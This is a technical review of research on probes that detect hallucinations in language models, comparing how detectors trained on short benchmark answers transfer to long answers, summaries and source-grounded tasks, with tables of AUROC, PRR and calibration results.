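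The comparison probes used the same four inputs but were trained on 256 claims from one set of biographies. In the earlier tests on short benchmarks, training on more than 128 to 256 examples improved results only modestly, so 256 is a reasonable number for a developer who can label some data. Srey and colleagues then tested both kinds of probe on eight other domains, including a second set of biographies. The table gives the average AUROC over these domains, with standard errors of about 0.01. In each cell, the first number is for training on the seven benchmarks and the second is for training on the 256 claims.

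| Input | Qwen 3 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the final token | 0.577 / 0.620 | 0.587 / 0.594 | 0.551 / 0.562 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.614 / 0.638 | 0.486 / 0.548 | 0.622 / 0.639 |
| Layer Top-$m$ | 0.687 / 0.623 | 0.606 / 0.560 | 0.609 / 0.542 |
| Internal Variance | 0.681 / 0.641 | 0.591 / 0.584 | 0.660 / 0.661 |
| Entropy, without training | 0.682 | 0.606 | 0.662 |
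| Energy, without training | 0.684 | 0.627 | 0.616 |

(Energy is a score computed from the raw outputs behind the token probabilities.)

The better training set depends on the input. For hidden states and the lookback ratio, training on the 256 biography claims gave better results on all three models, though sometimes only slightly. For Layer Top-$m$, training on the benchmarks was better on all three, by 0.05 to 0.07. Averaging the predictions of the three structured probes gave 0.673 on Qwen, 0.615 on Gemma and 0.660 on Llama. This makes averaging a safer choice than any single input when the developer has no labels for checking.

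Some combinations did no better than guessing. On Gemma, the benchmark-trained lookback probe scored between 0.44 and 0.50 across the eight domains. Its dependence on length may partly explain this, but not fully, since the same input did better on the other two models. The hidden-state probe for Llama scored 0.467 on artworks. But results for single domains are noisy. Only about 29 of Gemma's 637 claims about books were wrong, and the standard errors there are around 0.05.

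One example in the study shows the benchmark-trained probes at their best. Qwen wrongly attributed the invention of WiFi to a Victor W. Grantham at Hewlett-Packard. The hidden-state probe trained on biographies gave the claim that he worked there a 1.00 probability of being correct, while the benchmark-trained Layer Top-$m$ probe gave it 0.00.

Entropy, one of the three inputs to Internal Variance, requires no training, yet on all three models it ranked the claims at least as well on its own as the trained probe did. Training on the benchmark labels therefore did not measurably improve the probe's ranking on long answers. The best benchmark-trained method and the best untrained one scored within about 0.01 of each other on every model.

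Srey and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups are broadly competitive. They point out that their probes need one run of the model, while semantic entropy uses five samples. But entropy also needs only one run, so the probes don't have this advantage over it. Their remaining advantage would be returning a probability, if that probability were accurate.

### Calibration after the change of data

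In-distribution, the best input for ranking differed from the best input for calibration. Averaged over seven benchmarks and five models, the mean hidden state had the highest AUROC (0.828), with an ECE of 0.227. Internal Variance had a lower AUROC (0.756) but the lowest ECE (0.154), which is still a wide gap between confidence and accuracy.

In an appendix, Srey and colleagues measure ECE after transfer between benchmarks and conclude that better ranking doesn't always come with better calibration. Some inputs with a strong AUROC were poorly calibrated, while some of the simpler structured ones stayed comparatively stable. They chart ECE only for short benchmarks and report only AUROC for claims from long answers, so their results don't show whether a score of 0.8 on those claims corresponds to an 80% probability.

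A probe's scores can't be calibrated for both biographies and texts about books unless its inputs reflect the difference in error rates. In Qwen's test biographies, 33% of the claims were wrong, compared with 11% of its claims about books. If a probe correctly gives a claim in a biography a 0.8 probability of being false, correcting for the lower base rate with Bayes' rule means the same signal in a text about books would justify only 0.5.

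An experiment by Obeso and colleagues points to miscalibration in the opposite direction. They used LoRA probes on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, and replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token's probability of hallucination passed 0.5. If the probabilities were accurate, at least half of the remaining answers should have been right.

| Model | Questions attempted without the probe | Share of these answered correctly | Questions attempted with the probe | Share of these answered correctly |
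|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.1% | 27.9% | 19.1% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.1% | 19.7% | 2.2% | 48.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 29.5% | 18.6% | 7.6% | 37.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 59.8% | 9.1% | 9.2% | 23.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% | 5.5% | 11.2% | 11.3% |

The probes helped on every model, so their ranking carried over to some extent. But for Qwen, 89% of the answers with no token above 0.5 were wrong. The likely cause is again the base rate, since nearly all of Qwen's original answers were wrong and the probe had not been trained on such a difficult set. On Llama 3.3 70B, the threshold also blocked more than half of the correct answers.

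### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Obeso and colleagues compare probes trained on short answers with detectors trained on the same kind of long answers used in the test. In the comparison that Srey and colleagues emphasise, the competing detectors were instead trained on 256 claims from biographies and tested on books and landmarks. These detectors were weak, and their training labels made them weaker. GPT-5.4 Mini labelled the training biographies using reference evidence, with instructions to mark any claim the evidence didn't support as wrong. It labelled the other domains without evidence. Only 33% of Qwen's claims in the training biographies counted as correct, compared with 67% in the test biographies. The two sets of biographies cover different people, but the stricter labelling probably explains part of the gap.

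Srey and colleagues also report results on the biographies that supplied the 256 claims, where the competing methods have matching data. For probes on the final hidden state, the gap in these results is larger than the one Obeso and colleagues found.

| Model | Trained on benchmarks | Trained on 256 biography claims | Gap on these biographies | Average gap on the eight other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
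| Qwen 3 8B | 0.549 | 0.782 | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.558 | 0.741 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.551 | 0.661 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

At least for this input, a few hundred labels from the target can help more than 7,000 from short benchmarks, but most of the benefit disappears when the subject changes. With Internal Variance, the gap on the same biographies was 0.04 on Qwen and close to zero on the other two models.

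A probe can become less accurate when the subject changes, even if the answers stay the same length. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation*, trained a probe on claims from LongFact responses and tested it on claims from biographies. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and on false claims, was 71.1%, compared with 77.0% for a probe trained on biographies. Asking the model whether each claim was true gave 72.3%. Balanced accuracy depends on a threshold, so some of the loss may come from a shift in the scores that left their ranking unchanged. Han and colleagues (2025), who also trained and tested on long answers, had a better result. According to Srey and colleagues, Han's simple probes generalised to other subjects and to text by other models.

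How well a short-trained probe appears to do depends on what it is compared with. In both studies, these probes perform about as well as entropy or perplexity. Obeso and colleagues stress the gap between short-trained and long-trained probes, while Srey and colleagues stress that their probes perform about as well as methods that need more computation, but both descriptions can be true of the same detector.

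Some of the difference in the absolute numbers comes from the unit being scored. An entity's score is the maximum over a few tokens, so a single suspicious digit is enough to raise it. Srey and colleagues average most of their inputs over tokens, which dilutes the effect of any one token. On LongFact, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.760 for entities in Llama 3.1 8B's answers, while the best untrained method for claims in Srey and colleagues' study averaged 0.662 on the same model, though on different subjects.

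Qin and colleagues found even less signal. Token probability and entropy did not reliably beat guessing on 446 claims, half of them false, from LongFact responses by the older Llama 3 8B. Using only the least probable tokens, or only the tokens in entities, didn't help, so averaging is not the whole problem. The definition of an error may also matter, because Qin and colleagues counted a claim as hallucinated only if search results contradicted it, while Obeso and colleagues included entities that nobody could verify. Such entities are often obscure, and a model probably assigns them low probabilities whether or not they are right.

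Obeso and colleagues got their best overall results by training on long and short answers together, but their training data for each main model included 8,000 annotated long responses. Adapting a benchmark-trained probe with a few hundred claims from the target task would require less annotation, but Srey and colleagues leave this to future work.

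## Transfer to question answering and summarisation at five levels of shift

Obeso et al. and Srey et al. tested detectors on long answers that a model wrote without a source document. Stacey et al. also included summaries and answers about a passage, so their study comes closest to testing the move from short answers to summarisation. They trained more than 2,000 probes and released their training and test data as ProbeDrift, a Python library for repeating the tests. They conclude that current probes lose much of their ability to rank errors when the test data differ more than slightly from the training data.

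### Five training sets for each test set

ProbeDrift has six test datasets with at most 2,000 examples each. SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA have short answers, while XSum, PubMedQA and CNN/DailyMail have longer ones. For each test dataset, Stacey and colleagues trained every estimator on five different training sets. Each training set has 1,800 examples in total, so the more varied sets are no larger than the others.

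| Setting | Training data when the test is question answering | Training data when the test is summarisation |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | The test dataset's own training examples | The same |
| Leave-one-out | 200 examples from each of nine other datasets, covering both tasks | The same |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD (long medical answers) | SamSum (summaries of chats) |
| Several datasets, other task | 600 summaries each from SamSum, XSum and CNN/DailyMail | 300 answers each from SciQ, MMLU, TriviaQA, CoQA, TruthfulQA and MedQUAD |
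| One dataset, other task | SamSum | MedQUAD |

Training and test data can differ greatly even in the "same task" setting, where a probe tested on TriviaQA is trained on long medical answers. In the "other task" settings, the direction of transfer depends on the test dataset. For the three short-answer datasets, the probe is trained on summaries and tested on short answers. Only the tests on XSum and CNN/DailyMail measure transfer from question answering to summaries, and a third of the training examples in their varied setting are long answers from TruthfulQA and MedQUAD. No setting except the in-distribution one trains the probe on short answers alone.

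"Long" here means an average of about 37 words, or two to three sentences, so the results don't show what happens over a page of text.

The labels come from AlignScore, a model that rates from 0 to 1 how well a text agrees with a reference. The probes learn to predict this rating, and PRR measures how well the probes' ranking of the outputs matches the ranking by AlignScore.

### The estimators

SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction based on Language Model Activations) is a neural network with hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units. Azaria and Mitchell introduced it in 2023 to separate true statements from false ones. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they trained it on five topics, tested it on a sixth, and compared five layers between the middle and the end of two 32-layer models. Stacey and colleagues use the same network to predict the AlignScore of an answer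 that the language model wrote itself. Its input is the average hidden state of the answer's tokens, from either the middle or the last layer.

They also include UHead, the transformer that reads attention and token probabilities. Here it gives one score per answer instead of one per claim. MSP is the main untrained baseline.

The density-based methods come from Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*. The idea is that a token is suspicious if its hidden state lies far from those in answers known to be good. For each layer $l$, the method computes the mean $\mu_l$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma_l$ of the hidden states in good training answers. The Mahalanobis distance of a new token $t$ is then

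$$D_l(t) = (h_{l,t} - \mu_l)^\top\, \Sigma_l^{-1}\, (h_{l,t} - \mu_l)$$

The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on how much the hidden states normally vary in each direction. Suppose the hidden states have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 1 in another. Being 10 units from the mean in the first direction adds only 1 to a token's distance, while being 3 units away in the second adds 9.

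SATMD averages the distances of an answer's tokens at each layer, reduces these averages to ten numbers, and uses linear regression to predict the answer's quality from them. SATRMD first subtracts each token's distance to a background collection of text, so that it reacts less to tokens that are unusual in general.

These distances have a weakness under distribution shift. If the good training answers are all trivia answers, a news summary will be far from them whether or not it is right. A difference in distance between two summaries may then reflect their topic or style more than their errors.

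Vazhentsev and Rvanova's team also built hybrids with MSP. The simpler kind adds MSP to the regression as another input. HUQ, or hybrid uncertainty quantification, ranks outputs close to the training data by MSP. It ranks those further away by a weighted average of their MSP and density-score ranks, with the weight tuned on part of the training data.

### Results on Llama 3.1 8B

The table gives the average PRR over the three short and the three long datasets.

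| Outputs | Estimator | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Short | SAPLMA, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Short | UHead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Short | SATRMD | 0.47 | 0.17 | −0.11 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
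| Short | SATRMD with MSP as an input | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Short | HUQ with SATRMD | 0.61 | 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Short | MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long | SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Long | SAPLMA, last layer | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Long | SATRMD with MSP as an input | 0.17 | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Long | HUQ with SATRMD | 0.16 | 0.01 | −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
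| Long | MSP | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

On short answers, the middle-layer SAPLMA probe was the best of the purely trained methods after every shift, but MSP scored higher. A probe beat MSP only when it was trained on labels from the test dataset itself, and then by just 0.06. One hybrid, HUQ with SATMD, narrowly beat MSP in the leave-one-out test, scoring 0.59, but fell to −0.14 when trained on MedQUAD alone.

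SAPLMA had a PRR of 0.32 when trained on data from the test dataset, and at best 0.12 otherwise. On long outputs, MSP ranked no better than chance, so a developer can't simply switch to token probabilities when a probe stops working.

MSP's failure on summaries may depend partly on the test set-up. Its PRR was −0.13 on XSum and 0.10 on CNN/DailyMail here, but 0.303 and 0.329 in the TAD tests, which used the same language model. The TAD tests calculated PRR only up to the point where half the outputs had been discarded, and the prompts or quality labels may also have differed.

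Results for Gemma 2 9B were similar overall. SAPLMA fell from 0.58 to between 0.11 and 0.35 on short answers, and from 0.32 to between −0.05 and 0.10 on long ones. MSP scored 0.64 on short answers and −0.10 on long ones. However, SATRMD with MSP did better than SAPLMA in three of the four shifts on short answers, so SAPLMA's lead over the density-based hybrids doesn't hold for both models.

The main results come from a single random seed, probably a lucky one. Stacey and colleagues repeated the Llama experiments with middle-layer SAPLMA on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA using five seeds. The average leave-one-out PRR dropped from 0.36 to 0.31, and the average PRR after training on several datasets from another task dropped from 0.30 to 0.22. Training on four times as many examples hardly helped, with averages of 0.40 and 0.32 respectively.

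### Long inputs and long outputs

The per-dataset results help separate the effect of a long prompt from that of a long answer. The next table gives the PRR of middle-layer SAPLMA on Llama, with MSP for comparison.

| Test dataset | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
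| TriviaQA | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| CoQA | 0.52 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| XSum | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| PubMedQA | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 0.10 |

CoQA puts a passage in the prompt but asks for an answer of two or three words. SAPLMA kept more than half of its in-distribution PRR on CoQA in three of the four shifts, but at most a fifth on CNN/DailyMail. Input length can't be the main reason for the difference between CoQA and PubMedQA, because PubMedQA's abstracts are slightly shorter than CoQA's passages. PubMedQA's answers are about 15 times as long, but its medical content is also harder and more specialised, so answer length isn't the only possible explanation.

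For XSum and CNN/DailyMail, training on several datasets from the other task is the setting closest to transfer from short facts. SAPLMA scored 0.12 and 0.05 in this setting. It did no better with leave-one-out training, scoring 0.07 and −0.03, even though those training sets included 400 summaries from other datasets. Including some summaries in the training data is evidently not enough if they come from a different collection.

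The XSum result also weakens Bao and colleagues' case for transfer. Their probes seemed to work on XSum but may have relied on stylistic differences between the true and false summaries. In ProbeDrift, one language model writes all the summaries and the probe has to rank them by quality. The two studies also use different training data, so the result doesn't directly refute Bao and colleagues.

Whether the prompt includes a source text seems to matter in another way. On CoQA, the probe trained on MedQUAD, which has no passages, had a PRR of only 0.03, while the probe trained on summaries, which come with a document, had a PRR of 0.33. SciQ showed the same pattern less strongly. Its prompts probably include passages too, since Vazhentsev and Rvanova's team classify it as reading comprehension and probably used the same prompts as ProbeDrift, given that the MSP scores match on all six datasets.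 On TriviaQA, which has no passages, the MedQUAD probe did better than the ones trained on summaries.

This suggests that a probe transfers better between datasets that both supply a source text, or both lack one, even when the answers differ greatly in length. The SciQ results are noisy, though. After training on several sets of summaries, the standard deviation across the five seeds was 0.10, which is more than the 0.08 difference between SciQ's scores in these settings. The difference on CoQA is much larger.

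### Why the probe stops working

A probe could fail on new data because the hidden states no longer contain information about correctness, or because the information is there but in another direction. To examine this, Stacey and colleagues used partial least squares, which looks for directions in the hidden states that vary together with the AlignScore. If $h_i$ is the hidden state for answer $i$ and $q_i$ its AlignScore, the first direction is

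$$w_1 \propto \sum_i (q_i - \bar q)(h_i - \bar h)$$

They kept two such directions from layer 16 of Llama and measured the rank correlation between the fitted model's predictions and the actual AlignScores.

| Test dataset | Data used to find the directions | Correlation on those data | Correlation on the test dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | SciQ | 0.74 | 0.52 |
| SciQ | Nine other datasets | 0.54 | 0.46 |
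| SciQ | Three sets of summaries | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| TriviaQA | TriviaQA | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| TriviaQA | Nine other datasets | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| TriviaQA | Three sets of summaries | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| PubMedQA | PubMedQA | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| PubMedQA | Nine other datasets | 0.62 | −0.07 |
| PubMedQA | Three sets of summaries | 0.55 | −0.09 |

Directions found in PubMedQA's training examples had a correlation of 0.35 with the scores of new PubMedQA answers, so the hidden states still contain some information about correctness. Directions from the other datasets fitted their own datasets better but were useless on PubMedQA. On SciQ and TriviaQA, part of the relation between directions and scores carried over.

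For summaries, SAPLMA's in-distribution results support the same conclusion. When trained and tested on the same dataset, the probe reached 0.32 on XSum and 0.24 on CNN/DailyMail, so its inputs contained a usable signal. This is consistent with the changed relation between signals and correctness described earlier.

The directions might differ partly because AlignScore rewards different properties in a PubMedQA answer and a trivia answer, and not only because the language model represents correctness differently. In PubMedQA, Llama sometimes answers only "yes" or "no", and these bare answers get low AlignScores. A direction that detects bare answers would correlate positively with the scores without measuring medical accuracy. Stacey and colleagues found that separating bare answers from longer ones was not enough for good performance, and that the better and worse longer answers were still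 partly distinguishable in-distribution. The correlation of 0.35 probably reflects both the separation of bare answers from longer ones and the partial separation of better longer answers from worse ones.

### Layers, averaging and probe design

Stacey and colleagues tested several design choices on a smaller version of ProbeDrift, which contains only SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. This version has no summaries in its test data, and only PubMedQA has long answers.

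The choice between the middle and last layers made little difference in-distribution but a large one after a shift. Averaged over six language models, SAPLMA had an in-distribution PRR of 0.59 on the middle layer and 0.55 on the last. When it was trained on several datasets from another task, its PRR was 0.20 on the middle layer and 0.05 on the last. Twelve layers before the middle, its PRR was 0.42 in-distribution and 0.08 after the shift. The last layer probably transfers worse because the final layers prepare the next token, so their hidden states depend more on the wording and format of the answer.

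The best layer isn't always the middle one. For Qwen 2.5 3B, it was eight layers later, with a leave-one-out PRR of 0.34, compared with 0.09 at the middle layer. The later layer also had the highest in-distribution score. In the other five models, the best in-distribution layer was generally among the better ones after a shift. It may therefore be reasonable to choose the layer using the training data, even though the differences between layers there look too small to matter.

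The probe also needs one vector per answer, and there are several ways to get it from the tokens. The table gives results for Llama, averaged over the three datasets.

| Input to the probe | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | Several datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the answer's tokens | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Last token of the answer | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Random token of the answer | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
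| Last token of the prompt | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Average of the prompt's tokens | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Average of all tokens | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Averaging over the answer's tokens worked best, while including the prompt in the average lowered the leave-one-out PRR from 0.36 to 0.05. In PubMedQA, the abstract averages 239 words and the answer 37, so the answer contributes about 13% of the average, or less if the prompt contains other text. An XSum summary would contribute about 5%. The rest of the average comes from the text the model was given, which the probe isn't meant to judge.

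A probe on the prompt alone, without the answer, still had a PRR of 0.32 in-distribution. It probably learned which kinds of question in these datasets are difficult. This would help little on a different dataset, which fits the drop to 0.07.

The advantage of averaging over the answer must come from SciQ and TriviaQA, because on PubMedQA the average and the last token did about equally badly after a shift, with leave-one-out PRRs of −0.09 and −0.07 across Llama and Gemma. SciQ and TriviaQA answers have only a few tokens, so the advantage is consistent with the earlier argument that averaging dilutes local errors in long text.

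Changing the layer, the averaging or the architecture didn't help on long answers either. When Stacey and colleagues varied these on PubMedQA, the leave-one-out PRR stayed between −0.16 and 0.01. Their advice to use the middle layer and average over the answer is well supported for short answers, but following it did not measurably prevent failure on long ones in this test.

Hidden states transferred better than attention weights. On the three datasets, averaged over Llama and Gemma, SAPLMA had nearly the same leave-one-out PRR with either input (0.29 and 0.28). After training on another task, it scored 0.25 with hidden states and 0.13 with attention to the preceding token. Shelmanov and colleagues, who worked within biographies, had found that hidden states made their detector worse. Like ProbeDrift, Srey and colleagues found that hidden states transferred better. When they changed the answer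 format between short benchmarks on Qwen 3 8B, the average hidden state had an AUROC of 0.64 and attention 0.53. Density-based features did badly in their tests too, with SATMD at 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

The probe's architecture mattered less than its input. UHead's transformer, SAPLMA's network and a linear probe trained by gradient descent had PRRs of 0.21 to 0.26 when they used middle-layer hidden states and were trained on another task. A linear probe fitted with a closed-form solution had a PRR of only 0.05, presumably because an exact fit to 1,800 examples with thousands of inputs each picks up accidental patterns. Regularisation raised this to 0.11.

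### Retesting the probes trained on long answers

Obeso and colleagues found that training on long answers was necessary to rank errors in them well, so their probes might do better than SAPLMA on ProbeDrift's long datasets. Stacey and colleagues used the published probe for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on 10,000 examples and also adjusts the language model through LoRA. They treated each whole answer as a single entity.

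| Test dataset | Obeso's probe | SAPLMA, leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| CoQA | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| XSum | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| PubMedQA | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| CNN/DailyMail | −0.01 | −0.03 |

Stacey and colleagues conclude that the extra data and detailed labels did not make the probe more robust. This describes their results fairly, but the test changed much more than answer length.

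The most important change is that the target is now AlignScore, which measures how well the output agrees with a reference. Obeso's probe was trained to predict whether a name, date or number is true, using labels from web searches. Suppose an article reports a plane crash, and a model's summary correctly gives the airport, the airline and the time but leaves out that two people died. The summary contains no false entity, so the probe should give it a low uncertainty. If the reference is mainly about the deaths, the summary may still get a low AlignScore, and the probe's ranking would then count as wrong even though the probe had not failed at the task it was trained for.

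The probe was also applied to longer pieces of text. Its score for an entity is the maximum over a few tokens, and applying the same rule to a 54-word summary creates many more chances of a false alarm. Obeso and colleagues built the probe for the instruction-tuned version of Llama, whereas ProbeDrift's main Llama results are for the base version. This mismatch might explain part of the probe's weak result on TriviaQA, which was in its training data and where MSP reached 0.69.

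A change of target can't explain all the failures in ProbeDrift, since SAPLMA learned to predict AlignScore and still failed on long outputs after every shift. But the retest doesn't show that Obeso's probe is bad at finding false entities in summaries. To test that, an evaluator would need summaries with each false name or number marked, and score the marked entities one by one. Comparing the results with AlignScores for the same summaries would show how much of the failure comes from the change of target.

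### Falling back on token probabilities

MSP did better than the probes on unfamiliar short answers, so Stacey and colleagues propose to rely on it more as the data become less familiar. Their method is called Hybrid Back-Off, or HBO. It computes the Mahalanobis distance of a new example from the training data and ranks this distance among those of the $N$ training examples. With $r$ for the rank and $R = r/(N+1)$, the weight of MSP is

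$$W_{\text{MSP}} = \min(1,\; 0.5 + R)$$

SAPLMA gets the remaining weight. Before combining the two scores, HBO replaces each with the example's rank in the test set. An example closer to the centre than 90% of the training examples has an $R$ of about 0.1, so MSP counts for 60% and SAPLMA for 40%. HBO ignores SAPLMA for examples at least as far from the centre as the median training example.

| Outputs | Estimator | In-distribution | Leave-one-out | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
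|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | HBO | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Short | MSP | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Long | HBO | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| Long | SAPLMA, middle layer | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

On short answers from Llama, HBO was at least as good as MSP in every setting. In the last three columns it matched MSP exactly, which suggests that nearly all the test examples were too far from the training data for SAPLMA to affect the score. HBO therefore protects the developer from a bad probe without improving the probe. On Gemma, HBO's leave-one-out PRR was 0.61, slightly below MSP's 0.64.

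On long outputs, HBO performed worse than SAPLMA alone in all five settings on both language models. It shifts weight to MSP, which does not rank these outputs usefully. This harms even the in-distribution result, because HBO gives MSP most of the weight on familiar data too. If the test examples are distributed like the training examples, SAPLMA gets no weight on half of them and an average of 25% on the other half, or 12.5% overall.

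A different fallback wouldn't solve the problem. Stacey and colleagues tested nine untrained methods on the long datasets, including several that compare sampled outputs. The best method's average PRR was 0.10 with Llama and 0.07 with Gemma. Perplexity scored 0.24 on CNN/DailyMail with Llama, but only 0.01 with Gemma.

HBO's scores can be used to rank a collection of answers, but not to estimate the probability that a single new answer is right. They depend on the other examples in the test set, so the same answer can get 0.9 in one batch and 0.6 in another.

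### Advice to evaluators

Stacey and colleagues reviewed 16 earlier papers on probes to find out why their conclusions about transfer conflict. Three had no out-of-distribution test. Seven reported a method that beat all its baselines on average after a shift, but none of these used both an untrained method based on token probabilities and a probe on middle-layer hidden states as baselines. ProbeDrift's results suggest that these two baselines are the most likely to outperform a new method.

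In a leave-one-out test by Vazhentsev and colleagues, the density-based method HUQ with SATRMD had the best average rank, and they report that it generalises well. It clearly beat MSP on SciQ and MMLU, but the two were within about 0.01 of each other on MedQUAD and TruthfulQA. The test left out XSum, CNN/DailyMail and PubMedQA, where MSP is weak and a method that relies on it is most likely to fail.

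Their SAPLMA baseline was also much weaker than ProbeDrift's. Its leave-one-out PRR on SciQ was 0.09, compared with 0.57 for ProbeDrift's middle-layer version, although both used a middle layer of the same language model. The two studies used somewhat different mixes of training data, and may have combined the tokens or trained the network differently. A new method would look far more robust when compared with the weaker baseline.

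Stacey and colleagues therefore recommend including both kinds of baseline and testing both mild and severe shifts, such as leave-one-out and training on another task. They also ask researchers to reuse existing test sets, test short and long outputs, and publish negative results. Their recommendations do not include measuring calibration, so a study could follow all of them and still report only ranking performance.

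Across their levels of shift, answer length still varies along with task, subject and difficulty, as they acknowledge. Averaging over several datasets reduces the influence of any one dataset, but it can't separate the effect of length from that of task if all the summaries are long and most of the short outputs are answers to questions.

An experiment could separate them by using the same news articles throughout. The model would answer a question about each article in a few words, then in a sentence, then in a paragraph, and annotators would check every answer against the article. A probe trained on the shortest answers could then be tested on longer outputs with more claims, while the subject, source text and standard of truth stayed the same.

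## Detectors that compare an answer with its source document

When an answer is judged against a document in the prompt, a language model can have access to a fact and still get it wrong. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023), in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, give an example in which the prompt explains that three consecutive strikes in bowling make a "turkey". Llama 2 13B replied that it takes four. In another example, a news article reports a storm forecast and then a revised one. The model's summary combines the new forecast of 13 to 19 named storms with an upper limit of 11 hurricanes from the old forecast. All the numbers occur in the article, so a reader has to compare the summary with the article to notice the mistake.

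An estimator fitted on trivia answers learns the signs that a model lacks a fact, but misreading a document may leave different signs. CH-Wang and colleagues judge only faithfulness to the source, so they count even a correct fact as a hallucination if the source doesn't contain it.

Most of the estimators described so far use signals from the model that wrote the answer. A developer can instead use a verifier, a separate model that checks whether the answer agrees with the source. A verifier doesn't measure the writing model's uncertainty, so evidence about verifiers doesn't automatically apply to uncertainty estimators.

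### Attention to the source

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, introduced the lookback ratio, which Srey and colleagues later tested on long answers without a source. The ratio averages attention per token, so it also depends on the length of the source. Suppose an attention head gives 60% of its attention to the source and 40% to 10 generated tokens. With a source of 20 tokens, the ratio is

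$$\frac{0.6/20}{0.6/20 + 0.4/10} = 0.43$$

and with a source of 1,000 tokens it is

$$\frac{0.6/1000}{0.6/1000 + 0.4/10} = 0.015$$

The head divides its attention the same way in both cases. A real change in its behaviour can affect the ratio less than the difference in source length does. If the share going to the 20-token source fell from 60% to 30%, the ratio would drop only to 0.18. With the 1,000-token source, the same change would lower the ratio from 0.015 to 0.004, which would hardly affect a classifier fitted on short sources.

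Lookback Lens is a logistic regression on these ratios, averaged over a stretch of text. For Llama 2 7B Chat it has 1,024 inputs, one per attention head. The classifier gives some heads negative weights, so more attention to the source from those heads counts against the text. These heads also help it detect errors. When Chuang and colleagues kept only the 100 heads with the most positive weights, the AUROC for transfer from questions to summaries fell from 0.853 to 0.754.

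For training and testing, the model summarised 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles and answered 2,655 questions, each supplied with three documents, one of which contained the answer. GPT-4o marked the unsupported stretches of text. Chuang and colleagues scored either these stretches and the correct text around them, or every eight-token window, which counted as wrong if it overlapped a marked stretch. The table gives the AUROC for training on the same task and on the other task.

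| Input | Tested on | Marked stretches, same task | Marked stretches, other task | Windows, same task | Windows, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | Summaries | 0.888 | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0.661 |
| Lookback ratios | Questions | 0.912 | 0.820 | 0.871 | 0.660 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Summaries | 0.833 | 0.836 | 0.952 | 0.577 |
| Hidden states, layer 28 | Questions | 0.914 | 0.847 | 0.973 | 0.588 |

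Chuang and colleagues conclude that lookback ratios transfer better than hidden states, the opposite of what Stacey and colleagues found for attention in general. But on the marked stretches, detectors using hidden states lost less performance when moved to another task. Lookback ratios had a clear advantage only on windows, where both kinds of detector lost a lot. Windows are the more realistic test because a developer doesn't know in advance where an error starts and ends.

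The same-task results from hidden states look too good on windows. Windows should be harder to classify than marked stretches because they can mix right and wrong text, yet the AUROC on summaries was 0.833 for marked stretches and 0.952 for windows. Neighbouring windows share most of their tokens, so if some neighbours were split between the training and test halves, the classifier could partly recognise the test text. The real loss from transfer would then be smaller than it looks.

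Chuang and colleagues also used the classifier to choose among eight candidate continuations every eight tokens. After training on CNN/DailyMail summaries, it raised the share of correct XSum summaries from 49.0% to 58.6%, while a hidden-state classifier trained on the same data left it at 48.9%. On question answering, the first classifier reached 74.2% and the hidden-state classifier 73.0%, compared with 71.2% without either. These gains are useful, although moving from one set of news summaries to another is a small shift.

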